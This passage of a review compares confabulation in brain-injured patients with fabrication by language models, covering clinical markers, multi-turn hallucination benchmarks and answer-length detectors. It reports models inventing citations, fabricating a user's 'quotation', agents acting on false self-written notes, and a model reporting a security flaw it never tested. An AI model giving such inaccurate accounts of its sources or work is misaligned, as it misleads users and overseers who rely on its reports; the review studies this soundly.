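Gilboa and colleagues did find that the four confabulators made different kinds of mistakes from the comparison patients. As Nahum and colleagues describe it, the participants had to recite details of fairy tales and Bible stories. The confabulators produced about as many details as the others, but they mixed in details from other stories, as if someone retelling Snow White had her lose a glass slipper. They also added idiosyncratic details. In a recognition test, they accepted implausible lures and were no less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

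It makes sense that implausible errors are the more useful sign. Rensen and colleagues point out that a false word closely related to the right ones is hard for anyone to reject, and that even patients who don't confabulate may accept it. A patient who has learned a list of fruit and clothing might well add "pear", but an item that nobody would put on a shopping list is much easier to reject. A 2010 study by Kan and colleagues also found that unrelated errors distinguished confabulating patients better than the total number of errors did.

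Rensen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 51 patients and found only weak correlations. False words unrelated to the list had a correlation of 0.20 with both provoked and spontaneous confabulation, which was not statistically significant. For related false words, the correlations were 0.14 with provoked and 0.11 with spontaneous confabulation. Every patient in the study confabulated, so the researchers could test only whether patients who confabulated more also made more unrelated errors. This doesn't directly test Gilboa's finding, because a marker can separate two groups well without tracking severity within one of them. The evidence that strange errors are a better marker than numerous errors still comes mainly from very small groups.

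### Asking questions and watching behaviour

List learning and picture tasks only indirectly measure the confabulation that worries families and nurses. Two more direct methods are interviewing patients and questioning the people who look after them.

The best-known interview is Dalla Barba's confabulation battery, which has 64 questions and takes about half an hour. It covers the patient's own life, general knowledge and orientation, and includes questions to which almost anyone should answer "I don't know". *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes its use with C, a 61-year-old man who had been drinking a bottle of whisky a day. He said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother visited every week. He also said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had actually held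 30 years earlier. When asked about Marilyn Monroe's father, a question he should not have been able to answer, he said her father had been a chauffeur. Most of his confabulations concerned events in his own life.

Scoring such answers takes judgement. C also thought that Marilyn Monroe and the Pope had both been assassinated. The paper lists this among his confabulations about general knowledge but calls it an understandable error, and many healthy people hold similar beliefs.

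Healthy people normally give no confabulated answers in this interview. In the 2012 study, all 19 patients who took it gave at least one, but only seven acted on their confabulations. A threshold of one confabulated answer therefore identifies all seven but also wrongly flags the other 12, a specificity of zero for this form of confabulation. Those 12 did confabulate when questioned, which is what the interview was designed to measure. Using the full range of scores raises the AUROC to about 0.79. Without the questions about orientation, it falls to about 0.73, and the difference between the two groups is no longer statistically significant.

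For the Nijmegen-Venray Confabulation List, a caregiver answers 20 questions about the patient's behaviour instead of the patient being tested. The caregiver answers each question on a five-point scale, including whether the patient acts on confabulations. This takes 10 to 20 minutes and doesn't require the patient to cooperate. The list also covers spontaneous confabulation, which is hard to measure by asking the patient questions.

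*Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools* (Heirene, John and Roderique-Davies, 2018) reviews a trial of the list on 28 patients with Korsakoff syndrome and 24 long-term heavy drinkers with milder impairment. The trial also used Dalla Barba's battery and a test in which patients make up a short story from five picture cards and later try to recall it. The table shows effect sizes, meaning the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 or more is large.

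| Measure | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|
| Caregiver list, total score | 1.06 |
| Caregiver list, provoked confabulation | 1.19 |
| Caregiver list, spontaneous confabulation | 0.75 |
| Caregiver list, memory and orientation | 1.05 |
| Dalla Barba's battery | 0.66 on one of nine scores, no significant difference on the other eight |
| Picture-story test | No significant difference on either score |

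If the scores follow a normal distribution, an effect size of 1.06 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77, which is useful but far from decisive. The comparison also favours the list in two ways. First, the caregivers knew each patient's diagnosis, and because Korsakoff syndrome is well known for confabulation, they may have expected to see it and rated accordingly. Second, the groups differed in memory as well as confabulation. The list's questions about memory and orientation separated the groups about as well as the total score did, and patients with higher total scores tended to do worse on ordinary memory tests. Heirene and colleagues also criticize the lack of blinding, because it could have inflated agreement between caregivers who rated the same patient. That agreement was good for the total score but only moderate for provoked confabulation in the Korsakoff group.

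The three methods also gave different results about which patients confabulated most. The caregiver list correlated at about 0.5 with the picture-story test but only 0.17 with confabulated answers in Dalla Barba's battery, and the battery and the story test correlated at 0.11. At least two of these instruments must be measuring different things. Researchers therefore have no agreed standard for checking a new marker, and they usually rely instead on whether staff have seen the patient act on a false idea.

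### What changes when patients recover

A marker that reflects the cause of confabulation should improve as the confabulation fades. Bajo, Fleminger and colleagues (*Confabulation: What is associated with its rise and fall?*, 2017) followed 24 confabulating patients for nine months and compared them at the start with 11 other amnesic patients and six healthy people.

Scores on the two-run task fell over the nine months, and so did the number of confabulated answers in Dalla Barba's interview. But the two didn't correlate closely, so the patients whose scores fell most were not reliably the ones who stopped confabulating. Many abilities improve in the months after a brain injury, so two can improve together without being connected. Schnider's group has reported a closer match between task scores and recovery in patients who acted on false ideas. Part of the difference may be that Bajo's group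 measured recovery with an interview, which mainly picks up false answers to questions.

Memory for the patient's own life and certain tests of executive functions best predicted severity, both at the start and over time. In the most informative of these tests, patients estimated things that nobody is likely to have memorized, such as how fast a horse can gallop. To answer sensibly, a person has to notice when a first guess is absurd. This is at least similar to rejecting an implausible memory, so the result fits Moscovitch's theory better than Schnider's.

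It also seems to conflict with the Bern study, in which frontal tests did not separate the groups. But Bajo and colleagues examined who confabulates more among patients who already confabulate, and they used an interview that is sensitive to executive problems. In the 2012 study, scores on the same interview correlated at 0.86 with slowness on a test of switching between numbers and letters. Poor executive function may well make patients more likely to give false answers without determining whether they act on them.

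The confabulating patients were also more elated than the non-confabulating ones and less aware of their own difficulties. A nurse might notice both signs without a test, so they might help to identify confabulating patients on a ward. But neither was related to how severely a patient confabulated or to how much this changed over the nine months, so they can't show whether a patient is getting better.

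### The markers compared

Each comparison in the table below includes at most 28 confabulating patients. The three that used the two-run task to compare confabulating patients with other patients had five, ten and four confabulating patients. The AUROC figures are approximate, and a few more patients could change any of them considerably. The studies also use different criteria for who counts as confabulating, so the table doesn't rank the tests.

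| Marker | Confabulating and comparison patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False words in list recall | 6 and 10 (Schnider and colleagues) | AUROC 0.52 |
| | 9 and 18 (Nahum and colleagues) | AUROC 0.65 |
| Answers about invented things | 5 and 10 (Schnider and colleagues) | Caught 2 of 5, wrongly flagged 1 of 10 |
| Frontal lobe tests | 6 and 10 (Schnider and colleagues) | No difference |
| Two-run picture task | 5 and 10, mixed injuries (Schnider and colleagues) | AUROC 1 |
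| | 10 and 19, mixed injuries (Nahum and colleagues) | AUROC 0.89 |
| | 4 and 8, same kind of aneurysm (Gilboa and colleagues) | 6 of the 8 comparison patients also scored high |
| Staying with the old face when the disk fails to appear | 10 and 19 (Nahum and colleagues) | AUROC 0.94 |
| Disorientation | 10 and 19 (Nahum and colleagues) | AUROC 0.98, but part of the definition |
| Details from other stories, implausible lures accepted | 4 and 8 (Gilboa and colleagues) | More common in confabulators |
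| Dalla Barba's interview | 7 and 12 (Nahum and colleagues) | AUROC 0.79, or 0.73 without orientation questions |
| Caregiver list, total score | 28 and 24 (Heirene and colleagues) | Effect size 1.06, but raters knew the diagnosis |
| Elated mood and poor insight | 24 and 11 (Bajo and colleagues) | More common in confabulators, but unrelated to severity |

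## Why do language models fabricate in long sessions, and how like patients are they?

Patients confabulate after injury or illness damages an ability that healthy people have, but language models fabricate while working as built. Explaining why they do so therefore has to start with how they generate text.

### How an invented claim gets in

Each piece of text that a model predicts is a token, meaning a word or part of a word. The prediction is a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far:

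P(tₙ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ₋₁)

The software picks a token from these probabilities, and this procedure doesn't require the model to look anything up. If the text ends with "The test showed that", some continuation will be likely whether or not anyone ran a test, and an invented result can read as smoothly as a real one.

Training could teach a model to write "I don't know" at such points, but it often rewards guessing instead. Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right would score 0.1 points on average, more than the admission would. If the grader deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would score better on average only when the chance of being right was above 50 percent.

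Models seem most likely to guess when they have a little information. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions about obscure but real artworks and research papers and about works the researchers had made up. The models more often declined to answer about the made-up works, and more often invented details about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves faint traces in the training data, which make a guess worth trying, while a made-up work leaves none. They haven't tested that explanation directly. Still, the result suggests that questions with no answer, like the ones neurologists put to patients, can be a misleading measure of how readily a model fabricates, because a model can do well on them and still invent facts about things that exist.

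### How it gains standing

The model's claim then becomes part of the input for the rest of the session. Chat software marks who wrote each turn but not what each statement is based on, so nothing marks a guess from turn 5 as different from a result copied from a document at turn 6.

The problem may get worse when the source disappears. Gaskin and Claude (2026), in *Closed-Loop Confabulation in Long-Context Conversational AI*, an essay that credits Anthropic's model as co-author, describe a sequence like this one:

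1. A user writes that she might move to Leeds if she gets a job there.
2. The model's reply begins "Since you're moving to Leeds".
3. The conversation outgrows the context window, and the software drops the oldest messages, including hers.
4. The model's reply is more recent, so it stays. It is now the only record of what she said.
5. When she asks where the model got the idea, it produces a "quotation" from her that fits its own version.

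Every step is technically possible, but the essay is based on a single case and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Gaskin and Claude also predict two opposing effects from a larger context window. They argue that it delays the failure, because the user's words stay available for longer, but also that it increases fabrication, because more of the model's own text is there to cite. Finding out which effect is stronger would take an experiment.

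An agent can lose a source by condensing its notes as well as through truncation. When the agents in AI Village condensed their own notes, they left out their doubts but kept the conclusions.

### Rates by turn and by model

HalluHard is the most direct attempt to measure fabrication over several turns. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model plays the user and asks a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The tested model is instructed to cite a source for each factual claim.

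A second program then checks the citations. It takes five claims from each answer, finds the cited source, and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim. For programming, where citations are rare, the checker instead looks for packages, functions or installation commands that don't exist, and a single one fails the whole answer. To save money, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 conversations in each of the three citation domains, along with all 200 in programming.

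| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77% | 97% | 95% | 71% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 56% | 89% | 88% | 75% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 84% | 86% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
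| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |

These rates are high partly because the test is strict. In the legal domain, a response counts as a hallucination if it states the law correctly but cites the wrong page number, or if the source supports only part of its description. The checker is also imperfect. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time about whether the source supported the claim, compared with 93 percent agreement between two human readers.

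Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average fabrication rate, but it prevented a larger proportion of faulty references than of unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28 to 6 percent, while the share that the cited source didn't support fell from 74 to 52 percent. With search, models that fabricate typically cite a real paper but invent its contents. One reason is that they often couldn't open the papers' PDF files, so they cited documents they hadn't read. Search made no difference to GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal cases and slightly raised Opus's rate in programming.

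In the three domains with citations, the rate rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues think this is because models build on their own earlier mistakes. They found that 34 of GPT-5.2's 166 incorrect references from the first turn of the research conversations reappeared later, compared with 10 of 256 for Claude Opus 4.5. Repeated references can't explain much of the rise for a model like Opus, but errors can also carry over in other ways, such as when a false statement shapes the next answer without its citation being repeated.

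In programming, the rate fell with each turn. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations began with broad requests, such as building a whole program, and narrowed to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. Harder questions could likewise push the rate up, and a follow-up about a legal case or a paper may well require more obscure detail than the opening question did. The turn-by-turn figures therefore can't separate the effect of the model's earlier answers from that of the new question.

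### The same question with and without a history

In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a design that can separate them. They asked each of 801 questions about medicine, finance and law twice, once on its own and once at the end of a conversation of two to five turns in which the model had written all the earlier answers. A program compared the final answers with a checked reference answer.

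Most models did worse at the end of a conversation, mainly in that they gave fewer correct facts. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, the score for correct content fell from 19.9 to 17.7, while the hallucination score rose only from 3.5 to 3.8. A larger model in the same family had a similar rise in its hallucination score, from 2.8 to 3.1. On the finance questions alone, the small model's hallucination score fell slightly.

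KnowMT-Bench's scores of around 3 don't necessarily conflict with HalluHard's 60 percent, because the two benchmarks count different things. In KnowMT-Bench, Chen and colleagues count a statement as a hallucination only if the reference answer contradicts it. If a model adds an invented study that the reference answer doesn't mention, the statement is neutral and doesn't affect the hallucination score. HalluHard would count it. The weaker evidence in KnowMT-Bench is therefore about contradictions, and most fabrications in a long answer may not contradict anything in a short reference.

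Chen and colleagues also tried to find out what it is about a conversation that does the damage. Three of their experiments bear on this:

- They gave Qwen-2.5-7B different amounts of the earlier conversation before the final question. Its answers became wordier as the history grew, but hallucination showed no clear dependence on length.
- For 100 finance questions, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that people had written and checked. The final answers were then better than in an ordinary conversation, and also better than with no conversation at all.
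- They took 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well on its own and altered the turn just before the question. A true but irrelevant statement did some harm, an irrelevant error did more, and an error about the same subject did by far the most.

Some decline was bound to appear in the GPT-4o experiment, because Chen and colleagues had selected questions on which the model made no contradictory statements the first time. But that selection can't explain why relevant errors did so much more harm than irrelevant ones. Together, the experiments suggest that the content of earlier turns matters more than their number. This would also help explain HalluHard's rising rates, since most of its conversations began with answers full of unsupported claims.

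The remedies support this too. When Qwen-2.5-7B could search for documents at every turn, its score for correct content rose from 17.7 to 41.0 and its hallucination score fell from 3.8 to 2.0. Having a model summarize the conversation before answering helped less. It raised the larger Qwen model's score for correct content, but also raised its hallucination score from 3.1 to 3.3, perhaps because the summaries carried earlier errors forward.

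### When the evidence is still in view

In the cases so far, the source was missing or never existed, but models can also go wrong with the evidence in front of them. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 six-turn conversations about photographs. In the first two turns, the user asks what the picture shows. In the third, the user asks a question with a false premise, such as why an animal is running when the picture has no such animal. In the fourth, the user refers back to the false detail as "it" or "they", and in the fifth asks for a conclusion that depends on it. In the sixth, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again.

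| Correct answers by turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 47% | 52% | 49% | 78% |
| Seed-1.6 | 66% | 38% | 69% | 64% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 35% | 51% | 24% | 11% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 34% | 51% | 14% | 5% | 72% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model never loses the picture, and that the false conversation temporarily outweighs it. The collapse of the two weaker models at turn 5 and their recovery at turn 6 fit this well. But the turns differ in difficulty. Accuracy falls sharply at turn 2, before anything false has been planted, because the questions move to finer details. All four models also do better at turn 6 than at turn 1, so the last question may be easier, or the request to look again may signal that something is wrong.

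Even so, most of these models gave up the false idea as soon as someone pointed them back to the evidence, whereas HW, after hearing what his record showed, still said he had been married for four months.

Some AI agents have no one to do that. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied agents that write a note about what went wrong after each failed attempt at a task and read it before the next attempt. The tasks took place in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. One was to put a cool mug in the coffee machine. The agent's 14 notes on this task were all about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation repeated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

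Dixit and colleagues call this "memory confabulation" and distinguish it from ordinary hallucination because the agent stores the error, reads it back and acts on it. They searched old records of 134 tasks run with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 50 of these, the agent failed at least once and wrote a note. In 16 of those 50, at least half of the later notes were near-copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks named the right object.

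To find out whether the notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the agent's memory before every attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts now took one. Even without the notes, the agent still didn't solve the other 14 within ten attempts. So the false notes clearly hurt the agent on two tasks, but it probably couldn't have done most of the others anyway. Even this is uncertain, because the paper reports the original runs inconsistently. It gives an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the 16 tasks with the false notes, but also counts none of them as solved within ten.

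The figure of zero out of 121 also needs some caution, because a note counts as confabulated if it fails to name the object, whether it is false or only vague. Notes filed under the wrong task in the old records would look much the same. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-4o mini, every note named the right object, but the agent still solved only the two tasks it could do without memory.

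Better evidence helped somewhat. A program that listed the exact actions that had failed raised the share of notes naming the right object to 86 percent, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than before. In that additional task, the agent had been following a search route from a previous room layout, and the list got it to look elsewhere for a lamp.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments are mostly from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones fabricate less on simpler tests. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) tests whether a model invents evidence when asked for a figure that isn't in a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, invented none on any of the 204 questions, and GPT-5.5 invented none on 98 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it on only 81 percent, so the improvement isn't uniform even within one company.

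In September 2026, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 12.2 percent for its predecessor. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company changed the figures to 2 and 9.4 percent on the day of publication and later restored the originals. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI had published "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of questions. The drop may be real, but outsiders can't tell whether it would hold in a long session.

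We can't infer from a low error rate per answer what happens after an error. The Claude model that reported the credential flaw without any test was from the newest generation at the time, and its claim stood for sixty turns.

### Mechanism by mechanism

The likeness between patients and models depends on which part of the process one looks at.

| Mechanism | Patients | Language models | How close? |
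|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Bring up a real memory, often from the wrong time | Generate likely text, sometimes after the source has left the context window | Mismatch |
| Source confusion | Recall things they only talked about as things they lived through | Reuse their own guess or paraphrase as evidence | Close match |
| Persistence of old material | Take a past that was once real for the present | Reuse earlier text, much of which was never true | Loose analogy |
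| Monitoring | Have lost a check that healthy people have | Have no fixed check on each claim, though training and reasoning can supply a partial one | Loose analogy |
| Conviction | Feel no doubt | Write fluently, but may answer "I don't know" under slightly different instructions | Mismatch |
| Action on the false content | Pack a suitcase or leave for work | Search for days for a mailing list that never existed | Close match in behaviour |

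Patients and models both produce something plausible when they can't produce the right thing, but their retrieval problems can differ. Patients mostly have trouble retrieving what they have stored, while a model can't retrieve a user's message if the software has dropped it. The photograph experiment is closer to the clinical case, because the evidence was still there and a prompt brought it back into use.

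Source confusion is the best match between patients and models. Schnider reports that patients sometimes store a passing thought and later recall it as an experience. This closely resembles a model later presenting its own paraphrase as the user's words. The causes differ, since a patient has to work out where a memory came from, while a model usually has a label for each speaker until a summary removes it. Poor source monitoring also occurs in patients who don't confabulate. If the same holds for models, many sessions will show source confusion without serious fabrication.

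The agent that followed an old search route for the lamp came close to Schnider's temporal context confusion, since the route had presumably made sense in another room. Such cases seem to be in the minority. The mailing list in AI Village had never existed, whereas the psychiatrist who left her therapy sessions really had been a psychiatrist.

Unlike patients, who have lost a monitoring check that used to work, models have an unreliable one that developers can still improve. Models declined to answer questions about made-up artworks more often than about real ones, which takes some ability to tell the familiar from the unfamiliar. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder found patterns in a model's internal activity that go with inventing facts about unknown things, and could change the model's behaviour by adjusting them. Letting a model reason before it answers can also help.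 GPT-5.2's hallucination rate in HalluHard's legal cases was 46 percent without reasoning and 26 percent with the most reasoning. But more reasoning didn't always help, and DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models did about equally badly.

The comparison with patients is most misleading about conviction. In Kim and colleagues' tests, far fewer errors counted as confident and persistent once an added instruction allowed the models to answer that they didn't know. No one has reported that a single instruction has a similar effect on patients like the psychiatrist. A model's assured tone is a feature of its text, and inferring a belief from it would be a mistake.

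Agents act on false content much as patients do. In patients, acting on a confabulation is informative because it distinguishes a form of confabulation associated with failures on particular tests. But an agent's software carries out whatever the model writes in the right format, whether the idea behind it is sound or invented, so we can infer little from an agent's action about how the claim it acted on arose.

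### Two attempts to make the parallel exact

Borrill (2026), in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, calls the parallel between confabulation in Korsakoff syndrome and hallucination in language models "not metaphorical" but "formal". He argues that the model and the patient's brain both only move forward, committing to a token or a story before anyone has checked it against the world, so an outsider has to find the error.

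A formal parallel would need parts that correspond one to one and are connected in the same way. Borrill's table lists five shared properties, but clinical evidence conflicts with several of them. He describes confabulation as gap filling, but patients can act on false ideas without any tendency to fill gaps. He attributes it to hippocampal damage that prevents patients from storing new memories. Yet the confabulators in Bern could store new information, and Dalla Barba and La Corte expect complete destruction of the hippocampus to prevent confabulation.

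A more serious problem is that forward-only processing isn't specific to fabrication. Borrill attributes it to healthy human memory too, and a model writes both true and false sentences token by token. It therefore can't explain why some patients with severe amnesia act on false ideas and others with equally poor memories do not. Borrill is right, though, that fluency is no evidence that a claim has been checked, and that someone has to compare the claim with a source.

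*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) takes a more modest and more testable approach. It turns Kopelman's clinical distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation into three measurements: how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, as a sign of how confidently it delivers an answer; how much it elaborates; and the gap between its reported and actual confidence. The study applied these to 200 trivia answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards.

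With its reasoning mode off, the model refused to answer 69 percent of the questions and got 3 percent right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question, got 17 percent right and confabulated on 66 percent. The study classed 29 percent of the answers as spontaneous confabulation and 37 percent as provoked. Its labels agreed fairly well with a person's on 50 examples (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

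This is a useful way to describe errors, because two models with the same accuracy can fail very differently, but the clinical names don't fit. Every answer was a response to a question, so all of the confabulation was provoked in Kopelman's sense. The study uses "spontaneous" to mean confident and elaborate, which is a matter of style. The agreement with human labels shows that people and the program can sort answers into the same categories, not that the categories correspond to anything in patients. A change of setting also switched the same model from mostly refusing to mostly confabulating, which doesn't happen with any clinical type.

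### The case against the comparison

Critics of the comparison can point out that most clinical definitions of confabulation require the speaker to be sincere or unaware of the error. Both requirements assume a speaker who could have known better, and nobody has shown that this is true of a language model. Confabulation is also a departure from a person's normal memory, which usually works. A model has no earlier, healthy state, and the same process produces its fabrications and its correct answers.

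They can add that "confabulation" covers several forms that don't reliably occur together, so almost any failure by a model will resemble one of them. Someone who starts from the resemblance can always find a matching clinical marker, and may then trust it without testing it on models.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that it doesn't depend on shared causes. Clinical researchers have spent decades learning to tell false reports from true ones when both sound the same, and their methods, such as choosing a hard comparison group, apply regardless of what produces the reports. That seems right, but it only justifies borrowing the experimental methods, not assuming that the results from patients hold for models.

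A practical difference also favours the critics. Much of what goes wrong in a long session is in the text, where someone can find and remove it, but a doctor can't do that with a patient's memories. When Chen and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with checked ones, its next answer improved.

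## Does writing far more than the sources support signal fabrication?

The first proposed signal, the output-to-grounding ratio, rests on the idea that when a model has used up what its sources contain and keeps writing, the rest has to come from somewhere else. The ratio would be easy to compute, because a program can count words without understanding them. But the extra text may come from sound knowledge or reasoning, and a model can also invent something in a very short text.

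### Calculating the ratio

Over a whole session, the calculation is:

Ratio = words the model has written ÷ words of grounding input it has received

A moving window applies the same formula to only the most recent turns. Suppose a user opens a session with a 30,000-word manual, and the model then writes 300 words in each of 100 turns. The whole-session ratio is about 1. If the user's messages in the last ten turns total 100 words, the ratio for that window is 3,000 ÷ 100, or 30. The whole-session ratio is the better guide if the questions are still about the manual, and the window ratio is better if the conversation has moved on to something the manual doesn't cover, but word counts alone don't show which is the case.

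Both versions also depend on what counts as grounding input:

- The model's own earlier text shouldn't count. If a program treats everything in the context window as input, the ratio stays below 1 however much the model invents, at least while the whole session still fits in the window. Notes and files that the model wrote itself have the same effect.
- A repeated document should count once. An agent that opens the same file ten times has ten times the words but no more evidence.
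- Search results that have nothing to do with the answer shouldn't count. A search may return twenty pages, only one of them relevant.

The last correction is the hardest to make because someone has to match an answer's claims with the sources to find out which pages support it. That work already reveals the unsupported claims, so there is less reason to calculate the more accurate ratio.

### Two cases that the ratio gets wrong

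In the first case, a user gives the model a long report on a hospital and asks for a short summary. The summary is accurate except for one invented figure, a 12 percent fall in readmissions. In the second, a user writes a few lines asking for a full derivation of the mortgage payment formula, and the model gets every step right.

| | Summary | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding input | 20,000 words | 40 words |
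| Output | 200 words | 2,000 words |
| Ratio | 0.01 | 50 |
| Fabrications | One | None |

The sound derivation has a ratio 5,000 times as high as the summary with the fabrication. Any threshold low enough to flag the summary would also flag the derivation, along with almost everything else a model writes. The derivation needs no long source because it rests on reliable knowledge, and a reader can check each step. These cases show that the ratio can fail badly, but they don't show how often it does.

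### Answer length as a detector

If every answer has the same amount of grounding input, the ratio varies only with the length of the answer. Most of the available evidence comes from cases like this.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared simple measures of length with elaborate hallucination detectors. Without documents to consult, two small open models answered questions from three standard collections: 3,610 real Google searches (NQ-Open), 3,842 trivia questions (TriviaQA) and 4,150 reading-test questions (SQuAD). Another language model judged the answers. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three collections.

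| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning between repeated answers) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the wording was for the model) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore (variation in internal states between repeated answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of repeated answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
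| Variation in length between repeated answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Average length scored between 0.683 and 0.750 on every combination of model and collection. It outscored two of the three elaborate detectors in the table with Mistral, but none with Llama. Eigenscore was closely correlated with length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral), so it may partly be measuring length, using more computation.

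Many earlier studies made length look like a better signal than it is because they judged answers with ROUGE, which scores how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the usual pass mark, even when they were right. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the facts hadn't changed. The scores in the table don't have this problem because they come from a judge that considers meaning.

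But the instructions behind the table's results asked for concise answers, and the models first saw five examples of the expected format. A correct answer could be two words long, so a long answer was already unusual. The judge's labels also counted refusals as hallucinations. Refusals tend to be longer than two words, so length may have performed well partly because it detected refusals to answer rather than fabrication. The finding probably holds for short factual questions, but a long session has no standard answer length to compare against.

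Longer answers also have more chances to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of being invented, an answer with three claims has a 14 percent chance of containing an invention, and an answer with 30 claims has a 79 percent chance. Length would then predict which answers contain an invention, even though each claim in a long answer is no more likely to be invented. This probably explains much of the result in *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that read chest X-rays. Answers with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without, and length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782. But hallucinations were more common in the shortest fifth of answers than in the next fifth (59 percent against 35 percent), mainly because one model made many errors in very short outputs.

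*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tried to remove this effect. A model answered 50 questions from supplied text under instructions to be concise, neutral or detailed. The concise answers had the best raw scores for faithfulness to the text, but after a statistical adjustment for length, detailed answers scored 0.824 and concise ones 0.714. This adjustment is hard to make reliably because the instructions determined most of the differences in length, and 50 questions is a small sample. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to treat a raw correlation with length as evidence of how a model writes.

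### Running out of reliable facts

A better test is to ask for texts of different lengths and compare the share of facts that are wrong. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, at lengths from about 100 to 500 words. A program split each text into single facts and searched for support, first in Wikipedia and then through Google.

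The share of supported facts fell from 94.5 percent in 100-word biographies to 90.5 percent in 500-word ones, and from 98.1 to 96.9 percent in the other descriptions. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains between eight and nine times as many errors as a 100-word one, but the error rate per fact less than doubles. Length is therefore a much better predictor of how many errors a text contains than of whether a particular claim is false.

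Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations for the decline, using the biographies:

- **Error propagation.** They changed a correct detail in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and had the model continue. The accuracy of the first sentence fell by 14 percentage points, but that of the second fell by only 0.5, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate overall than in the original. In ordinary biographies, an unsupported fact made the next one a little more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect didn't reach further.
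- **Long context.** They had the model write a section of 100 to 500 words on the person's early life or personal life, followed by 200 words on the person's career. The career section was about 92.5 percent accurate however long the earlier section was.
- **Exhaustion of reliable facts.** They compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided between two. Across both conditions, each topic received the same total number of words. Dividing the text raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, for example from 82.5 to 85.4 percent for early life and personal life.

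They conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then turns to less certain ones. For example, when GPT-4o wrote 100 words about the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, it said he became chief justice of a high court in February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly gave the year as 2009.

Exhaustion is the best supported of the three explanations, but the effect may be smaller than it appears. The checking program agreed with people on 89 percent of 786 facts, so its error rate is larger than the differences it measured. Random mistakes would matter little, but longer texts contain more obscure facts, which are harder to confirm with a quick search, so the program may have marked some true details as errors.

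The result on error propagation is also narrow, because little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with conversations, an error did far more harm when it was about the same subject as the next question than when it was irrelevant. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that right and wrong answers tended to come in runs when a model had to supply several facts in one response. These runs don't prove that one error causes the next, since a model may know some subjects better than others. Early errors probably spread when later claims build on them, and not otherwise.

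### Changing the amount of evidence

These experiments varied the amount of output. If the ratio of output to evidence matters, fabrication should also increase when the evidence shrinks, and two studies are relevant to this.

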